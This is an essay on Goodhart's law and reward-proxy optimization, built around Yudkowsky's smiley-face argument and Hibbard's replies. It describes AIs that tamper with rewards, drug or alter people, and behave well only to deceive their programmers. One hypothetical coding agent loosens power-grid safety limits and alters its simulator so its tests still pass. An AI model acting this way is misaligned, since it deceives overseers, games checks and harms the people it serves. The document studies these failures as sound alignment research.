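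To test whether reward models have such tails, Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts with two open reward models, and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. This evidence is indirect because they measured the scores, not the errors. It also doesn't explain why strong optimization reduced the target in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the target.

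### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Researchers now use the name "Goodhart's law" for many failures of this kind. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort these failures into four variants (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) and note that several often occur together.

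Regressional Goodhart is the case of independent error, in which selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes it as the easiest variant to beat, by using Bayes' rule to estimate the target from the score. In the normal example, this means halving every score, which prevents disappointment but leaves the ranking, and therefore the choice, unchanged. In the heavy-tailed example, the correction does change the choice, because someone who knows how the errors behave should prefer an answer that scores just above 2 to one that scores 100.

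The one-in-a-million proxy is an example of extremal Goodhart. Its scores are correct up to 1 and meaningless above that, and selection moves into the meaningless range. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it can handle. They also include measures learned from too narrow a range of cases, so extremal Goodhart covers a recognizer that misjudges molecular smiley-faces because it learned only from human faces. Goodhart's law therefore already covers part of the misgeneralization reading.

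In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing the thing it is meant to measure. A teacher who changes students' grades doesn't teach them anything, and an AI that wires faces into smiles doesn't make anyone happy. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that gives longer answers higher scores. A policy trained on those scores may write longer answers that contain no more information.

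Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with goals of its own. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. Hibbard's machine fits this pattern well because its makers tie its reward to a measure, and it finds a way they hadn't considered to raise that measure. Gao and colleagues did not expect deliberate manipulation in their experiments because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that their results might not hold for models capable of it.

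### When the proxy leaves something out

Limited resources are one reason that optimizing a proxy can make the world worse than it was. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The AI's proxy covers only some of the attributes.

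Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and none can fall below 0. If the system shifts resources evenly toward the first two, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy keeps increasing past that point and peaks when the attributes are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

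Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level there. Otherwise the system could lower a missing attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy. Their second theorem gives a condition under which optimizing any incomplete proxy takes value below any chosen level, as long as a missing attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every minimum value, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have at least that value is closed and bounded. This means that nobody can keep trading one attribute for another forever without value dropping below the minimum.

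The philosopher Sven Neth objects to this condition on two grounds. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), he points out that the theorem shows a loss only if the missing attribute can fall far enough, and perhaps it can't. His example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, with value x + y and the resource limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Neither attribute can fall below 0, and the proxy is happiness alone. Optimization ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0, so value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world starts with 3 of each, but rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, if it starts with 2 of each.

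Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes every value function with a limit on how bad things can get. Optimizing a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is such a limit.

He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's. Together with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, this implies that complete optimization leaves the world worse than it is now. The inference is short, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether Actual Balance is true. It plausibly is for Hibbard's recognizer if the missing attribute is the number of living people, since no quantity of smiles in other materials would make up for having no people alive.

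The result covers only the long run, and Neth notes that it does not establish how soon the harm begins. It also applies only to proxies that omit an attribute, so it does not cover a proxy that includes everything people value but weights it incorrectly.

### Proxies that pass the test

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study that case, along with proxies that are merely wrong somewhere. In their scenario, researchers train an agent until its value function passes a test of similarity to human values, then let it optimize the world. The paper examines whether a disastrous value function could pass the test.

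They define an optimizer as any procedure that takes a value function that scores states of the world, a starting probability for each state and an amount of optimizing power, and returns new probabilities. With zero power, the probabilities stay the same. More power never lowers the expected score. As power grows without limit, the probability concentrates on states that score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and the expected score approaches the maximum. One such procedure, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(power × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

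A value function is catastrophic if optimizing it drives expected human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the optimizer and the starting probabilities. The paper also has a weaker version, in which expected human value ends up at or below some chosen level.

In the simplest case, the world has finitely many states with values from 0 to 1, and the test limits the fraction of states on which human and agent may disagree. By Theorem 4.1, if human values vary between states but never reach 1, a catastrophic value function can pass the test if and only if the test allows disagreement on at least one state. The proof raises the worst state's value to 1 and leaves the others unchanged.

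Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. If both trains turn, they crash.

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose the four states start out equally likely, with an average human value of 0.5. A Boltzmann optimizer with a power of 1 barely lowers the average, to 0.49. At a power of 10, the crash has a probability of 70% and the average falls to 0.26. At 50, the crash is more than 99% likely. With twenty switches there would be 1,048,576 states, so even one disagreement in a million would be enough to cause the same failure.

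The result is milder if people regard some states as perfect, with a value of exactly 1. By Theorem 4.2, when human values take at least three levels, a catastrophic value function must score every perfect state and at least one other state incorrectly. If it scored one perfect state correctly, that state would share the top score, and an optimizer might choose it. The test can therefore safely allow more errors when there are more perfect states.

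The team also considers a world that varies continuously, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Here the test allows the agent's score to differ from human value by more than some tolerance, but only with a small probability on a randomly sampled state. Theorem 5.1 shows that a catastrophic value function can always pass, however small the tolerance and the probability. The function in the proof has a spike with a score of 1 at the worst state and slightly lowered scores at the best states, so the spike is the unique maximum. It also has a narrow dip elsewhere, because every value function in this model must reach both 0 and 1. If the spike and the dip are thin enough, random samples will almost never land in them.

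This is the one-in-a-million example again, with a proof that no random test can rule it out. But the proof builds the spike on purpose. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the spike isn't a natural function, and that they show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing how likely training is to produce each value function. They mention evidence that neural networks favor simple functions, and an isolated spike at exactly the worst state is probably not simple.

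Their result about wrong weights doesn't depend on spikes. The agent values the same attributes as people do but may trade them off differently. Its optimum lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where increasing one attribute means reducing another. Theorem 6.1 shows that for any state on this frontier, some choice of trade-offs makes it the agent's favorite. In the paper's example, a restaurant's agent values the number of meals it serves and customers' satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it buys the cheapest ingredients and serves as many meals as possible to customers who hate them. The worst the agent can do is choose the worst state on the frontier, which in some worlds is nearly as good as the best state but in others is the worst possible state.

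### How much information a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information about the target a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize the proxy.

In their model, every outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. A designer gives the agent a proxy reward, which scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them. The designer has to fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

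Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The contemporary value is the best that a policy can do on average when it contains no information about the environment or the true reward. Their example is a robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over. The primordial value is the best average result when a fully capable agent maximizes a reward function unrelated to the true one. A superintelligent robot with a random reward might rearrange the whole world to maximize it, so they expect the primordial value to be close to zero and well below the contemporary value. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which can lie anywhere from slightly above the primordial value up to the contemporary value. If the threshold is set at the contemporary value, anything worse than the untrained robot's performance counts as catastrophic.

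They also describe a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid. Its proxy counts outages and passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that cause them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An untrained agent couldn't do this because it would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

Theorem 1 gives the minimum information, in bits, for a proxy that keeps performance at or above the threshold:

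information ≥ (1/a) × D(s, b).

Here s is the safety threshold, and b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities s and b:

D(s, b) = s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂[(1 − s)/(1 − b)].

This factor grows as good outcomes become rarer among the outcomes an unrelated reward would lead to. If s is 0.5 and b is 0.01, it is about 2.3 bits. The other factor depends on a, the attainability of the easiest outcome to produce. An outcome's attainability is the average probability that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed. With the first factor at 2.3 bits, the proxy needs at least 2,300 bits if a is one in a thousand, and at least 2.3 billion if a is one in a billion.

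The toy case in the paper shows why the factors multiply. There are endlessly many outcomes, of which a small share, say 1%, are safe and the rest unsafe. Each outcome has a random label from 1 to 1,000. The environment selects one label at random, and only outcomes with that label are attainable. The agent produces the highest-scoring attainable outcome. By assumption, policies lead to safe outcomes more than 1% of the time, so a random policy does better than an attainable outcome picked at random.

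The designer doesn't know which label the environment will pick, so the proxy needs a good first choice for most of the 1,000 labels. Information about the outcomes with one label doesn't help with the others. Raising the chance of a safe first choice from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits per label, or 2,300 bits in total. In effect, the proxy has to contain a plan for every environment the agent might face.

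For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative, and the terabytes matter only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough to identify a safe one, however long its full description. Even the smaller figures would require a lot of labeling. A labeler's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so 2.3 billion bits would take at least 2.3 billion choices. A reward model also gets information about human values from the text its language model was trained on, which would reduce the number of choices needed.

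The theorem makes the very strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one smiling person is happy would then reveal nothing about the next, so no learner could generalize. Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts has the same limitation, and real learners generalize far better than either implies. The theorem also assumes that an outcome's value is independent of whether the agent can attain it.

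Theorem 2 relaxes the first assumption. It divides outcomes into groups with the same true reward, so a learner that knows one outcome's reward knows the whole group's, but still learns nothing about other groups. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the attainability of the easiest group to reach. An agent can reach a group by producing any outcome in it, so a may be much larger and the minimum much smaller.

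Marklund and colleagues argue that the minimum would remain enormous. For an environment without chance, they assume that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, so a group is no easier to reach than one of its members. This assumption seems doubtful for broad groups. A power grid can work normally in countless ways, and an agent that couldn't produce one of them exactly could probably produce another. If all outcomes in which the grid runs as usual formed a single group, a would be close to 1, and the theorem would require only a few bits. The theorem therefore sets a high minimum mainly where human values divide outcomes into a great many small groups, each hard to reach and none informative about the others. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

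### What "any fixed proxy breaks" means

Some fixed proxies hold up under any amount of optimization, so the claim that they all eventually break is false if taken literally. A proxy that doubles every target value gives the wrong value for nearly every outcome, but it has the same best outcome as the target. In the normal example, the scores are wrong almost everywhere, and the target still rises without limit as optimization increases.

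For a proxy to rank a bad outcome above a good one, it must overrate the bad one by enough to cancel the difference in their true values:

error on bad outcome − error on good outcome > value of good outcome − value of bad outcome.

At the railway junction, the left side is 1.0 and the right side is 0.9. For the search to end in disaster, the bad outcome must outscore every good outcome the agent can reach. The agent must also be able to produce the bad outcome, search hard enough to find it, and do so before anyone corrects the proxy.

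The inequality also shows that a small error can't cause a large loss in a single choice between two outcomes, so a proxy whose errors are small everywhere is safe from the worst cases. Strong search exploits the proxy's worst-case error, which is its largest error on any outcome the search can reach. Developers usually measure average error, which can be very low even if the proxy is as wrong as possible about one outcome in a million.

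## Failure with a recognizer that makes no mistakes

Near the end of "Magical Categories", Yudkowsky argues that the result would be a disaster even if the recognizer made no mistakes. He supposes that Hibbard has taught an AI a concept that covers every human facial expression Hibbard would call a smile, and nothing else. Molecular smiley-faces would then score zero, because the AI has learned the labeling people want instead of the other one that fits the same training pictures.

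### A perfect concept of a smile

As in the smiley-face story, the AI behaves well as long as pleasing its programmers is its only way to get smiles. Once it is powerful enough, it rips off people's faces, wires them into permanent smiles and starts making copies.

The recognizer classifies all of this correctly, because a wired face and an exact copy of it both have the expression that Hibbard would call a smile. The score still tracks smiles, but it no longer tracks happiness, because the AI has found a way to produce smiles without pleasing anyone. If a contented person smiles for 30 minutes a day, wiring the same face to smile all day and night produces 48 times as much smiling, and the AI can keep making copies until it runs out of matter.

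Hibbard could object that he wouldn't call a wired face a smile if he knew what caused it. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it defines a smile by its cause rather than by the expression itself. A recognizer that took the cause into account would have to detect whether the person was happy, which would make it a happiness detector.

The essay says the AI behaves well at first because it lacks other options. A commenter under the essay suggested that if the AI values only the number of smiles, the programmers' smiles are worth almost nothing compared with those it could make later, so an AI that understood this would behave well mainly to trick them. Yudkowsky had allowed for both explanations in 2003, when he wrote that a happiness detector would appear to work until the AI could replace humans with mannequins, or for as long as it calculated that it would lose the fight. An AI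 that merely lacks the means might misbehave in a simulation that offers them, but an AI that is deceiving its programmers might behave well there too.

### A perfect detector of happiness

If the recognizer instead detects happiness itself, without error, wired faces are no longer rewarded, but the AI can still drug people. Durant Schoon raised this possibility on a mailing list on 14 May 2003, warning of an invasion of "bliss-bots", tiny machines that would act on serotonin, a brain chemical involved in mood. Schoon also regarded happiness as a signal that someone has achieved a goal, not as a goal in itself.

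Hibbard answered two days later that brain chemicals give only short-term happiness, and that an intelligent AI would learn this. He agreed that happiness is a signal in the human brain, but thought the AI should value observing that signal, because this would link its values to people's. The link holds only while people's own goals produce the signal. For example, the AI learns something about a person's values when they are happy after finishing a novel, but if a drug produces the same feeling, it learns only that the drug works.

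On 29 May Hibbard proposed a regulation for learning machines above a certain speed, which he guessed might be 10¹⁵ operations per second. Their only initial value would have to be recognized human happiness, without the measures of health and wealth he had suggested in 2001. Yudkowsky replied with two separate objections, the pleasure drug and the mannequins. A perfect detector of happiness would reject a mannequin because it is not a person. But a drugged person may really be happy, and the detector would be right to register that.

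Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, specified that machines should value expressions of long-term life satisfaction, and weight the long term heavily enough not to pander to immediate pleasure. He cited the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's observation that people who strive for immediate pleasure don't find happiness, while people with a purpose outside their own pleasure do. This is a good reply to objections about the drugs that exist now, but it relies on facts about present drugs and brains, and a superintelligent AI could change both.

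In June 2006 Robin Lee Powell attacked Hibbard's strong scenario, in which the AI recognizes emotions as accurately as any human. Powell said the AI would find people's pleasure centers and leave them on. When Hibbard pointed to long-term life satisfaction, Powell replied that leaving the pleasure centers on was long-term life satisfaction, and that otherwise the AI could switch on the "satisfaction centers". Hibbard answered that most people wouldn't recognize someone in that state as satisfied with life, because they look for physical and social activity, love, meaningful work and curious conversation. He said the AI would share their judgment, and asked why it would go ahead with this treatment if Powell could tell that people would object to it.

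Powell wrote back, "*I* care about what people say they want," whereas Hibbard's AI would care only about making them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions.

Hibbard had the stronger argument about pleasure centers. Someone lying motionless in bliss does not have the life he described, and a detector that accurately recognized the life he described would give a low score. But an AI could also alter people and leave them active, affectionate and talkative. A woman who badly wants to be a surgeon might, after the AI changes her brain, find sorting buttons just as meaningful. She would have friends, enjoy her work and sincerely say that she is satisfied with her life. A detector that reported her as satisfied would be correct. Listening to her wouldn't help either, because she would have objected only before the change.

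### Hibbard's admission

Hibbard eventually accepted an objection of this kind. In a short note from September 2012, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he wrote that the AI would maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He acknowledged the error in his 2001, 2004 and 2008 presentations of the idea, and credited the general problem to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) was slightly less firm, writing that the 2001 proposal "may" cause AI to alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness. A drawing in the book shows an AI that earns rewards by helping a human, then performs brain surgery on the human so that it gets the rewards whether or not it helps.

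In the 2012 note, Hibbard still called the smiley-face claim an error and added that his admission had made it moot. These positions are consistent because the smiley-face outcome requires a recognizer that accepts a picture as a happy person, while the outcome he admitted can occur with a recognizer that reads every person correctly. Calling the claim moot is also fair if the only question is whether to build the 2001 design. But the note doesn't mention the wired faces, an example Yudkowsky had used four years earlier to make a closely related point.

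### Whose ratings count

The note names a replacement for the old idea, a design in which the AI learns a model of each person and asks the modeled person to rate possible futures from 0 to 1. The obvious method is to ask people as they would be in the future under consideration. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, points out that this gives the AI a motive to change what people value, and proposes asking people as they are now. An invented example shows the difference:

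| Possible future | Rating by the person now | Rating by the person living it |
|---|---|---|
| Friends, useful work and some disappointments | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A new brain that loves sitting in an empty room | 0.1 | 1.0 |

An AI will alter the person if it maximizes the ratings in the last column, but not if it uses the middle column. Hibbard also fixes the list of people whose ratings count, because the AI could otherwise create new people who are easy to please. If everyone alive rates their life at 0.6, adding an equal number of people who rate theirs at 1.0 lifts the average to 0.8 without helping anyone. He does not prove that the design avoids all unintended behavior, and notes that the modeled people would only visualize a future, not live in it.

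Fixed ratings also go out of date. In the 2014 book, Hibbard asks whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and concludes that the AI must update its values periodically. But if the AI will take its values from people in the future, it has a reason to influence those people beforehand.

Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, tries to remove that reason by giving a value of zero to any action that makes people easier to please. The test compares two ratings of the same events:

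change = rating by people after the action − rating by people before it.

In the strictest version, the action gets zero if the change is positive at any later time. This would rule out the operation on the would-be surgeon, but perhaps also good music teaching, which leads students to enjoy concerts they would once have found dull. Hibbard acknowledges that the rule's success depends on how accurately the AI's model generalizes from past actions to future ones. It therefore matters again how the AI handles unfamiliar cases, this time actions instead of faces.

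### Reward as the goal

The general problem that Hibbard credits to Hutter and Dewey does not involve faces. Hutter's book describes AIXI, a mathematically idealized reinforcement learner that no real computer could run in full. Hibbard reports that Hutter discussed the possibility that AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from humans, might manipulate or threaten them to get more reward. Hutter raised the question again in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), in a list of questions about AIXI that were mostly still open.

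Better recognition helps against threats. A frightened teacher may hand out rewards or force a smile, so threats can work on a human judge and even on a perfect recognizer of smiles. They don't work on a perfect detector of happiness, because frightened people aren't happy. But altering people to be easily satisfied works on all three.

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) argues that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. Since people have other goals, such agents will often act in ways that conflict with them. Engineers can make reward depend on a useful task, but a capable agent can change the things in the world that link the task to the reward. In Hibbard's summary, Dewey's agents modify their environments to maximize reward without doing what their designers intended. The argument doesn't depend on how accurately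 happiness is measured, and the people whose happiness supplies the reward are also part of the environment.

Dewey's alternative is a value learner, an agent that starts out uncertain which utility function (a rule that gives each course of events a value) is the right one. If u stands for a candidate function and h for the history of the agent's actions and observations, Hibbard gives the agent's valuation as

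value of h = sum over all candidates of P(u | h) × u(h),

where P(u | h) is the probability that u is the right function, given what has happened. Someone's happiness could then serve as evidence about what that person values, instead of being the thing to maximize. The designers still have to specify what counts as evidence. Because h includes the agent's own actions, a badly chosen rule could again make it worthwhile to alter people. Hibbard also observes that the whole sum is itself one utility function that never changes.

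Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain power so that it can intervene in how its reward is provided. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares such an agent to a grizzly bear that gets fish for playing a human's games and loses interest in the games once it understands where the fish come from.

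These arguments all concern agents that pursue reward itself, and training may not produce such an agent. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a simple agent may merely associate high reward with actions that satisfy people. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat incentives as a guide to what agents do as they become more capable, and note that behavior also depends on the training algorithm, the data and chance.

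### Look-alikes, sensors and people

The word "wireheading" makes these failures easier to confuse. It refers to experiments from 1954 in which rats pressed levers to send electric current into their brains' reward centers and preferred this to eating. According to Hibbard, people use it both for an AI that deludes itself about its rewards and for one that alters the humans who supply them. Making look-alikes is a different failure from both.

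| What the AI does | Examples | Would better classification prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes look-alikes | Molecular smiley-faces, mannequins | Yes, if it covers every look-alike the AI can make |
| Tampers with the sensor or the score | A picture glued in front of the camera, an overwritten score | Sometimes for a fake picture, never for an overwritten score |
| Changes the people | Wired faces, drugs, altered desires | No |

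In 2005 Hibbard cited his confidence in future recognizers to dismiss the prediction that machines would create huge numbers of smiling dolls. This is a relevant answer to look-alikes, because an AI has no reason to make dolls if its recognizer gives them no score. But the recognizer has to reject every look-alike the AI could make, since a strong search will find any exception. Adding another signal may only change what the look-alikes have to resemble. For example, when Hibbard proposed in 2004 that the AI learn its definition of happiness from people's agreement, Yudkowsky imagined tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

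Everitt and Hutter give the example of a picture placed in front of the camera. A better classifier might notice the picture's edge. But if the fake reproduces the camera's signal exactly, no classifier that sees only this signal can detect it, because identical inputs get identical scores. An AI that overwrites the score bypasses the classifier.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that the agent value states of its world model, which it learns from its own actions as well as its observations. An agent that has glued a picture to its camera can then take that into account. Hibbard shows with simple examples that such agents can avoid deluding themselves. Under this proposal, his happiness detector would judge the people in the AI's model instead of images of them.

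Even an accurate happiness detector doesn't protect the people. The model represents the altered woman accurately, and the detector correctly detects that she is satisfied. Engineers can stop the wired faces by replacing a smile recognizer with a happiness detector, but this changes what they measure rather than making them better at measuring smiles.

A recognizer that keeps learning from people is more vulnerable to manipulation than a fixed one. Everitt and Hutter distinguish reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its objective, from reward tampering, in which it changes the objective to match the world. With a fixed recognizer of happiness, drugging people is gaming, because the objective stays the same and the drugged people satisfy it. In Hibbard's later versions, the recognizer keeps relearning from people what happiness is, so that it stays up to date as they change.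 This gives the AI another reason to change people, because altering them can also alter the objective. For example, the AI could teach people to call any convenient state happiness.

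## Which reading the argument needs

The smiley-face story makes four claims, and a reader can accept or reject each one separately:

1. Large error: the recognizer gives some worthless outcome a higher score than any outcome people would accept.
2. Reach: the AI can bring that outcome about.
3. Choice by score: of all the outcomes it can bring about, the AI picks the one with the highest score.
4. No correction: nobody changes the recognizer or stops the AI in time.

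If all four premises hold, the AI brings about something people wouldn't accept, because its choice scores at least as high as the worthless outcome, which outscores everything acceptable. The premises don't determine which unacceptable outcome it chooses, so the argument can succeed even if nobody ever makes a molecular smiley-face. Some people who tell the story mean it only as an example of a result that nobody yet knows how to rule out.

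The conclusion follows only if every premise holds. Yudkowsky's young AI already has the flawed recognizer and pursues high scores from it, but lacks the power to bring about the outcome the argument predicts. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 had a flawed proxy and training that pushed the model toward the flaw, but OpenAI noticed the problem and withdrew the update.

The misgeneralization reading is mainly about large errors, and the optimization reading about choosing by score. Simple arithmetic shows how well each supports the argument without the other.

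### Search without a large error

Write V(x) for the value of an outcome x to people and P(x) for its proxy score, both on the same scale. Suppose the two never differ by more than e on any outcome the AI can reach. Let b be the best reachable outcome by people's standards, and c the one with the highest score, which the AI chooses. Then:

V(c) ≥ P(c) − e, because the score overstates c by at most e;

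P(c) ≥ P(b), because c has the highest score;

P(b) ≥ V(b) − e, because the score understates b by at most e.

Putting the three lines together gives

V(c) ≥ V(b) − 2e.

On a scale from 0 to 1 with e = 0.05, the AI's choice is at most 0.1 worse than the best outcome. The gap can reach 0.1 because if the best outcome is worth 1 and another is worth 0.9, but both score 0.95, the AI may choose either.

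The bound doesn't depend on the number of outcomes or the AI's intelligence, so it holds for a search through ten outcomes or through 10¹⁰⁰. It also holds when the AI is uncertain about the results of its actions and maximizes the expected score, because an average of errors can't exceed the largest error. The shared scale does matter, because rescaling a proxy changes its errors without changing what the AI chooses.

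The simplest version of the optimization reading, that any difference between proxy and target is enough for disaster, is therefore false. If the AI's choice is worse by L than the outcome it should have chosen, its recognizer must have misjudged at least one of the two by at least L/2. A galaxy of smiley-faces with no people in it is worse by almost the whole scale, so the recognizer's error must be at least about half the scale.

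This is less comforting than it sounds, because e covers every outcome the AI can reach, and nobody can check them all. Even if the recognizer stays the same, e can grow as the AI gains powers that let it reach unfamiliar outcomes.

### A large error without search

Now suppose the score is badly wrong, but only about a small share q of outcomes, and each mistake causes a loss of at most 1, the full range of the scale. For an outcome chosen at random, the average loss is at most q.

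The table lists the possibilities, with the one-in-a-million proxy in the last two rows. Ordinary outcomes again have values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and a search picks the highest-scoring of ten million outcomes.

| Errors in the score | Search | Average value obtained | Average value with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.05, on any outcome | None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| At most 0.05, on any outcome | Best of 10 million | At least 0.90 | 1.00 |
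| Total, on one outcome in a million | None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total, on one outcome in a million | Best of 10 million | 0.00005 | 1.00 |

Only the last row is a disaster, and average error doesn't predict it. The rare mistakes add about 0.000001 to the average error. A score that is off by 0.05 on every outcome has an average error 50,000 times as large, but it is much safer to maximize.

Fluri and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind for reward models in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one available. A sufficiently low expected error on test data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of expected error, there are realistic data distributions that still allow high regret. This happens mainly because optimization changes the policy's behavior so that it no longer resembles the data.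 Similar problems persist when developers restrain the policy with penalties like those in RLHF.

The 2e bound shows roughly how low "sufficiently low" has to be. If an outcome makes up a share d of the test data and the average error is ε, the error on that outcome can't exceed ε/d, because a larger error would by itself push the average above ε. When the rarest reachable outcome has a share d, the AI's choice is at most 2ε/d worse than the best. To keep that loss below 0.1 when d is one in a million, the average error must be below one in twenty million. If an outcome never appears in the test data, as a molecular smiley-face presumably wouldn't, the average error doesn't limit the error on that outcome.

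### Small errors that add up

The bound applies to errors on whole outcomes, but Hibbard's recognizer scores one face or voice at a time. Suppose the machine adds up these scores.

Suppose also that the recognizer is very nearly right about molecular smiley-faces, giving a real smile 1 point and a molecular picture 0.001. Eight billion smiling people then score 8 billion points. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. If one molecular picture takes a million atoms, a single body has enough for 7 × 10²¹ pictures, which score 7 × 10¹⁸ points in total. That is nearly a billion times the score for all of humanity smiling.

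An engineer who showed this recognizer a molecular smiley-face would see a score of 0.001 and reasonably conclude that Hibbard was right and the picture hadn't fooled it. But when scores add up, a negligible error on a single picture becomes an enormous error in the outcome. The premise of large error therefore requires much less than it seems to in the exchange between Hibbard and Yudkowsky, where both discuss whether the recognizer would class the picture as a smile.

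Other ways of combining scores avoid this problem. If the machine averages over faces, adding low-scoring pictures lowers the result, though Hibbard had good reason to distrust averages. A cut-off that sets every low score to zero would also work, provided that no molecular picture scores above it, but the AI would have an incentive to look for one that does.

### Smiley-faces and wired smiles

Both of Yudkowsky's images need all four premises, and they differ only in where the large error comes from.

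The molecular smiley-faces the AI makes aren't smiles, but the recognizer misgeneralizes and scores each one as a smile, or gives each one enough partial credit for the points to add up. If it gave every such picture exactly zero, the premise would be false for this outcome.

With the wired smiles, the recognizer is correct about every face. The error is in using smiles to stand for what people value. The bound applies to this error as it does to recognition errors, because V stands for the target itself. P(c) is high and V(c) is terrible, even though the score measures smiles perfectly. The same is true of drugs and altered desires, where the recognizer may even be right that people are happy.

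Yudkowsky gives the AI its own nanotechnology in both images, but the two failures may require different levels of capability. Replacing the surface of a planet with molecular pictures takes machinery that nobody has. Keeping a single person smiling by unpleasant means takes much less, so an AI might be capable of a small version of the second failure long before it could cause the first at any scale. People would also be more likely to notice that small failure, so the condition that nobody corrects the AI would be harder to meet early on.

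So the argument needs strong search in both cases but misgeneralization in only one. The optimization reading is right about what the images share, as long as it isn't taken to mean that search alone can cause the damage.

### The 2022 dispute over what Yudkowsky meant

In 2022, commenters on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long discussed AI risk, disagreed about which failure Yudkowsky meant.

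One commenter argued that the story concerns only a badly learned concept, with Yudkowsky predicting that Hibbard's recognizer would learn something superficial about faces instead of happiness. As evidence, the commenter noted that Yudkowsky described the result as a utility function of "smiles" and never argued that happiness would be a bad goal even if the AI had a sound concept of it. The commenter treated whether happiness would be enough as a separate question, and thought it probably would be if it included things like curiosity and self-actualization. The commenter compared the story to the "diamond maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that should make as much diamond as possible. The difficulty there is getting the AI to have the right concept of diamond, and nobody in that debate worries that diamond is the wrong thing to want.

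The commenter on the other side said that the main point had always been that an AI can know what people want and not care, and cited a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger to that effect. Pressed on Hibbard's plan in particular, this commenter listed three separate failures:

- AI systems of modest ability will have great trouble learning a concept like happiness, which people themselves don't understand well.
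- By the time an AI does understand what people want, they will probably have little control over its training.
- Even with a perfectly clear concept of the goal, nobody knows how to make an AI pursue it.

These correspond quite closely to large error, no correction and choice by score.

The same commenter also described how a recognizer trained on human labels can learn from the labelers' mistakes. Suppose people watch 1,000 short clips and mistake 20 unhappy actors for happy people. A recognizer that detects real happiness will match 980 of the labels, while one that detects what looks happy to the labelers will match all 1,000, so training favors the second. An AI that maximizes the second recognizer's score will get very good at deceiving people. The commenter suggested that, in the limit, the result might be surprisingly close to a universe of smiley-faces, good enough to convince a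 rater who watched for fifteen seconds, although no raters would be left.

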